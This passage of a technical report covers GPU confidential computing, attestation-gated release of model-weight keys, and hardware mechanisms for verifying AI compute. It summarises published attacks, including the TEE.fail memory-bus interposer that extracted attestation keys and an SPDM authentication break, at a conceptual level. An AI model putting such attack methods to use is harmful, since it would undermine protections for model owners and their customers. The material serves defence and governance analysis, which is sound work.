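An attacker needs physical or similarly low-level access to the PCIe link to exploit any of these flaws. In a security advisory for Xeon 6 processors with TDX Connect, Intel (2025) listed information disclosure and escalation of privilege as possible effects, rated the severity low and issued guidance. AMD's EPYC 9005 processors were also affected. PCI-SIG corrected the specification with an erratum and asked manufacturers to apply it through firmware updates.

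These flaws do not affect a bounce-buffer deployment, which doesn't rely on IDE. A customer using TDISP should check that both the processor and device firmware include the fix, and refuse a device whose measurements show older firmware.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Three attacks published in 2025 exploited the connection between the processor and its memory chips. WireTap and Battering RAM used an interposer between the memory module and its socket on servers with older DDR4 memory. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue then extended WireTap to newer DDR5 servers in an attack called TEE.fail. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Xeon 6 among the affected platforms.

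The VM's memory encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. An attacker can record the ciphertext of values that have few possibilities and build a dictionary that translates it back into plaintext. TEE.fail used this to extract the keys with which an Intel server signs its attestation evidence. It also recovered signing keys from a VM protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

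An attacker who has an Intel server's attestation key can sign false evidence that an ordinary VM is a confidential one. The researchers used such evidence to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's confidential GPUs and run AI workloads with no TEE protection. The GPU's own key remained safe. The GPU's report can show that it is genuine and in confidential mode, but the customer relies on the processor's evidence to know that the VM using the GPU is also protected. If that evidence is false, the customer may send the decryption key for its model weights to a VM that the operator can read.

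Link encryption does not protect against an interposer on the memory bus, because it ends at the root port. The memory controller encrypts the data again with a different key before sending it to the memory chips, and an interposer there captures this second ciphertext, however strong the link encryption was. TDISP doesn't help either, because a remote customer relies on the same processor attestation to learn that the TSM has locked and started the GPU.

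Intel and AMD answered that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models. Nvidia's position is less clear. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against interposers on both PCIe and DDR memory among the goals of Nvidia's confidential computing, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". The GPU's memory is harder to tap because it sits inside the same package as the GPU chip. A customer worried about the operator's staff therefore has to ask who can open the server, because attestation doesn't provide that information.

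### Analyses of SPDM

If an attacker could break SPDM's authentication, a VM might accept a false device. Cremers, Dax and Naska analysed version 1.2 of the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exist within the model. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023) models the protocol's main modes, and *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024) covers how they interact.

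The second analysis found an attack that completely broke authentication in the mode where the two sides start with a shared secret key. An attacker who controls the messages between them can combine steps from different modes to impersonate one side. The researchers carried out the attack on SPDM's reference software. DMTF rated the flaw critical and adopted their fix in the software and the standard. The researchers then proved that, within their model, the corrected protocol has no such attacks.

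TDX Connect authenticates devices with certificates, so the attack does not apply directly to the procedure for admitting a GPU. The attack still shows why a device should disable SPDM modes it doesn't need. The proof assumes that the underlying cryptography works and doesn't cover TDISP or errors in a manufacturer's firmware.

### Nvidia's confidential GPU mode

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, examines the bounce-buffer mode on an H100. The researchers looked at what an attacker who controls the host's software could see in shared memory. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left the bookkeeping data around them in plaintext. An attacker could use this to follow the driver's activity, and could possibly make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

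The researchers found smaller leaks elsewhere. The time a transfer took could reveal its size, and the signals confirming that the GPU had erased memory were unprotected. When they scanned the GPU's registers from the host, confidential mode hid almost all of them, but 1,042 locations still returned values whose purpose Nvidia has not documented. They did not recover any weights or prompts. They also could not determine how Nvidia protects much of the data that applications send, because that part of the driver is closed-source.

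They reported the findings to Nvidia's security team but mention no reply in their paper. TDISP could remove some of these leaks, since the driver could then keep its bookkeeping in private memory. It would not make the closed parts of the driver or firmware easier to inspect.

### Post-quantum migration

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most devices use for certificates and key exchange. The AES-256 encryption in IDE is much less vulnerable, but its keys are sent over an SPDM session that begins with a key exchange. An attacker who recorded both the session and the link's traffic could decrypt them years later. To forge a device's certificate, an attacker would need a quantum computer while customers still trusted that device.

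DMTF added post-quantum algorithms for signatures and key exchange to SPDM in version 1.4, published in 2025. They can be used only if the TSM and the device both support the new version and the manufacturer issues suitable certificates. A GPU whose permanent identity key uses an older algorithm may need new hardware.

Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography and trusted I/O to TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, published in October 2026. Intel (2026) already describes its memory encryption and microcode authentication as ready for quantum computers, but neither protects the key exchange with a GPU. Strengthening memory encryption against quantum computers would not stop TEE.fail, which exploits repeated ciphertext without breaking the cipher.

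## Using device attestation to protect model weights and verify compute

A developer that runs its model on another party's servers can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until attestation shows that an approved VM with an approved GPU is requesting it. Some researchers also propose using attestation to check how companies and countries use their AI chips. Attestation suits the first task better, because the server can't run the model without a key that the developer controls. A regulator usually has nothing comparable to withhold from a chip's owner.

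### Releasing the key to the weights

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* covers the case in which a customer runs a provider's secret model on servers outside the provider's control. A key broker, a service that releases keys only under a set policy, holds the key to the weights. The procedure has six steps:

1. The provider builds and signs the VM's disk image, encrypts the weights, and gives the key broker the key and the policy.
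2. The operator configures the server and its GPU, then starts the VM from the provider's image.
3. A verifier sends the VM a fresh nonce. The VM collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, adds measurements of its own software, and ties everything to the nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and the policy.
5. If everything matches, the key broker sends the key to the VM over a secure channel.
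6. The VM decrypts the weights in its private memory, loads them onto the GPU and starts to accept requests.

Intel, which runs a service for checking such evidence, considers the combination of processor and GPU evidence more secure than GPU evidence alone.

The key must also reach only the VM that supplied the evidence. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, proposes a temporary key pair for this. The VM creates the pair and includes the public key in its signed evidence, and the broker uses that public key to encrypt the model key. An attacker who presents another VM's evidence cannot decrypt the model key without that VM's private key.

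Security also depends on where the broker runs. A broker run by the cloud provider is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights. The developer can avoid this by running the broker on its own machines, but then has to secure it and write the code that checks the evidence. A third option is to run the broker inside a TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory.

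#### Example: a firmware update blocks the key

Suppose the policy accepts a single version of the GPU's firmware, whose digest begins with 7c41. The operator installs a newer version during maintenance and restarts the VM. The processor's evidence matches the policy, the GPU's certificate chain leads to Nvidia's root certificate, and the GPU's signature is valid. But the signed firmware digest now begins with e90a, so the verifier rejects the evidence. The broker keeps the key, and the VM cannot decrypt the weights. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* describes this behaviour as failing closed.

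The digest alone doesn't show whether the new firmware is an improvement or an attack. The provider can review the update and add its digest to the policy, or the operator can reinstall the old version. If the update fixed a security flaw, the provider should also remove the old digest. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall the flawed version and still qualify for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of the same attack using outdated VM software.

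### What TDISP adds and leaves open

Nvidia's bounce-buffer mode already supports this procedure and keeps the weights encrypted on their way to the GPU. TDISP would add a locked configuration and the TSM's record of which VM the GPU's interface belongs to. A provider could then approve only disk images whose software waits for the GPU to enter the RUN state before requesting the key. The broker would still depend on that software to check the GPU's state. TDISP makes the path to the GPU faster and harder to interfere with, but it does not control what the VM and the GPU do with the weights.

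Approved software can still leak model weights. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out that a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, and that a program able to export the weights can still do so after attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect the source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the source and check that the result is identical to the program in use. According to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, the Canadian AI company Cohere plans to publish the full serving software of its Model Vault product so that auditors can look for leaks.

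A launch measurement can also cover too little. Many companies package their applications in containers that share one VM, and manage them with Kubernetes. Two containers in the same VM produce the same attestation even if they run different programs, according to *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* (Confidential AI). If the broker checked only the launch measurement, one container could obtain another's key. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes a related problem, that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential VM. The paper's system measures the application separately, releases keys only to that application, and disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

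A model's answers leave the VM by design, and a customer can collect enough of them to train an imitation. Attestation does not prevent this, because the requests look like ordinary use. An attacker who has compromised the serving software could also hide pieces of the weights in the answers. If a service sends 40 kilobytes of text per second, extracting 160 GB would take at least 46 days, so limiting output gives the developer time to notice. The limit is less effective against imitation, which doesn't require a copy of the weights.

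GPUs running a large model also exchange data over connections that TDISP does not protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their design. Nvidia offers NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A developer whose model spans several such systems also has to protect the network between them, and should require evidence from every GPU before releasing the key.

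All these checks depend on attackers not having the keys that sign the evidence, such as the server key that TEE.fail extracted. Theft of a manufacturer's signing key would be worse, because the thief could certify any number of false devices. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. Developers can reduce the risk by accepting only machines they know. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes recent work that combines a VM's attestation with evidence that its host is a specific registered machine in a secured data centre, so that a key stolen from some other server would not be enough.

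### Recommendations for protecting weights

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise its advice for the top two, SL4 and SL5, which should withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nations. RAND strongly recommended confidential computing for models that need these levels, once the technology was available, and set three conditions:

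- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- The TEE generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- The developer specifies the code in the TEE in advance, has it audited and signs it.

Current products do not clearly meet the first condition, because Intel and AMD exclude attacks such as TEE.fail from their threat models. The second condition rules out an ordinary external key service. In Nvidia's procedure, the provider supplies the key to a service on the provider's premises. That service would qualify only if it ran in a TEE. Confidential AI's broker runs in a confidential VM. The third condition depends on work the developer must do, because no device standard can replace it.

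For SL5, RAND also recommended having a team of experts search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that developers of dangerous models may want to keep the weights secret even from their own staff, starting with training. An attested inference server offers little protection if an unencrypted copy remains on the training cluster or in a backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the decryption key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until the VM needs it.

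### Products and standards in 2026

Nvidia's reference architecture for running secret models on a customer's own servers, last updated in June 2026, includes its key-release procedure. Nvidia compares this arrangement with two older ones, access over the internet, which protects the provider's model, and open weights on the customer's servers, which protect the customer's data. Confidential computing is meant to protect both. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a VM image without remote login or an administrator's command line. The provider must register the image's digest before the broker releases a production key.

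On October 21, 2026, Nvidia added Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing service that runs without virtual machines. According to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets frontier model developers run their models on dedicated servers at other companies' sites and manage the software themselves. Cohere plans to use it in Model Vault, and Google Cloud is extending support to its GB300 NVL72 machines. Nvidia places the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary, but the provider still houses the server. Nvidia's product page does not mention TDISP.

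The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is an open format for the release policy. The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a server must present. The model's builder and the key's custodian both sign it. The server must renew its authorisation before it expires, or else stop serving the model and erase the key.

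In the manifest's public demonstration, the broker released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The evidence was synthetic, however, and Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the broker and the workload ran in one ordinary Python process. The 91 checks in the accompanying test suite also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, so they show that the policy logic works but not that the hardware protects the weights. OPAQUE says that it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers.

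### What a regulator could learn

Some governments regulate AI according to training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures from developers themselves, without an independent technical way to verify them. Device evidence could answer some of a regulator's questions:

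| Question | Device evidence | What the regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip is this? | The manufacturer's certificate and a signature from the chip | A register of chips and their owners |
| Which firmware does it run? | Signed measurements | Reference values and a review of the firmware |
| How is it configured, and for which VM? | The TDISP interface report, with the processor's evidence | Knowledge of what the VM's software does |
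| Where is it? | None | A timed response or an inspection |
| How much has it computed in total? | None | A meter that the owner cannot reset |
| Are there other chips? | None | Sales records, power data or inspections |

TDISP delivers its evidence to the VM, so a regulator would depend on the VM's owner to pass it on. An undeclared chip produces no evidence, so finding it takes other methods. Ansari mentions electricity records and infrared images that can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, but power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulation.

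#### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, called for exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. A server can calculate a chip's maximum distance from the time the chip takes to return a signature, although the signature itself does not reveal the chip's location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a nonce and receives the signed answer 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Each millisecond the chip spends computing the signature adds 100 km to this bound.

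An owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the answer travel faster than light. But someone who has extracted the chip's key could answer from a computer near the server while the chip is elsewhere. SPDM could supply the signed answer if the firmware responds quickly and predictably. A location check does not need the rest of TDISP because it involves neither a confidential VM nor private memory.

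#### Workload verification

Other proposals build on confidential computing directly. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists attested inference in a TEE among its verification methods. This would let an outside party confirm that a particular model in a particular configuration produced a given output. A regulator could use this to check that a company serves the same model it submitted for safety tests. With TDISP, the GPU could be part of the TEE that produces the evidence.

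The VM's launch measurement does not cover weights that the VM loads later, so the approved software would have to compute their digest and add it to the signed evidence. The large providers did not offer this kind of verification to users in 2026. *Beyond Training* found that Google did not extend its confidential VMs to its Vertex AI inference service, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference.

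*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that TEEs and confidential computing already provide, or nearly provide, several of the functions that governance proposals assign to special chips, such as preventing unauthorised copies of a model from running. But it notes that most confidential computing still runs only on processors and that most chips do not yet offer full governance functions.

Regulators can also classify workloads from outside, without a TEE. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested them against owners who disguise their training runs, and accuracy falls when a run spans several providers.

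#### Compute meters and flexible guarantees

To verify total compute, a regulator needs a running count. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use, but they were built for debugging and the owner can access them through the firmware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want accelerators to disable performance counters during protected computation because detailed readings can leak secrets. A compute meter for regulators would therefore have to report only a coarse total.

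A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would use a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip, count operations and enforce agreed limits. A DSM also enforces rules inside a device, but its rules protect one tenant's interface and do not limit what that tenant computes. FlexHEG does not depend on TDISP, though SPDM could carry signed readings from the guarantee processor to a verifier.

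Another design spreads small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that decreases with each authorised computation. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use up to about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The blocks would be hard to disable all at once, but no single enclosure would protect them. Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years for widespread deployment.

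### Objections and replies

In treaty verification, the chip's owner may be the adversary, with years of undisturbed physical access and a state's resources. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that recent TEEs gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for low overhead. Ansari replies that governance hardware needs to make tampering evident, not impossible, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections do for nuclear material. This is technically easier, but it requires inspectors who can visit the chips. An interposer that the owner removes before a visit may leave no trace in the attestation evidence, so inspectors would also need physical seals or continuous monitoring.

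The host can also disconnect a TDISP device at any time, and an owner who doesn't want scrutiny can run the GPU without confidential mode. A regulator could treat missing reports as a violation. If the owner depends on someone else's model, expiring authorisation, as used in the Weight Custody Manifest, discourages disconnection because the server loses the key. This doesn't help against a government or company that trains its own model, since it can run the weights without anyone's permission.

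Verification would also depend on a few manufacturers. Schambach and colleagues' verifier checks an Nvidia GPU using Nvidia's certificates, revocation service and list of approved measurements. Only the kernel module of Nvidia's confidential computing system is open source, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). A rival government might reasonably fear that Nvidia, or the US government through it, could approve false evidence or hide a function in the firmware. FlexHEG's designers recommend open designs for the guarantee processor, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which both sides could inspect. Both sides would still have to check that the factory followed the design. Concentrated production could also help regulators, because a few companies could add the same mechanism to most advanced chips. Ansari warns that this opportunity may pass before the mechanisms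 are ready.

Finally, a government could use a mechanism that stops chips remotely to shut down another country's hospitals or businesses in an unrelated dispute, and an intruder who stole the licensing keys could do the same. Attestation alone carries less of this risk, since a verifier can read evidence without being able to control the chip. The risk grows when a chip needs regular permission to work, as with usage allowances or keys that expire. Requiring signatures from several parties would prevent one government from changing the rules alone, but a party could still block any renewal that needs its signature. A treaty would therefore also have to specify what happens to running systems when the parties disagree.
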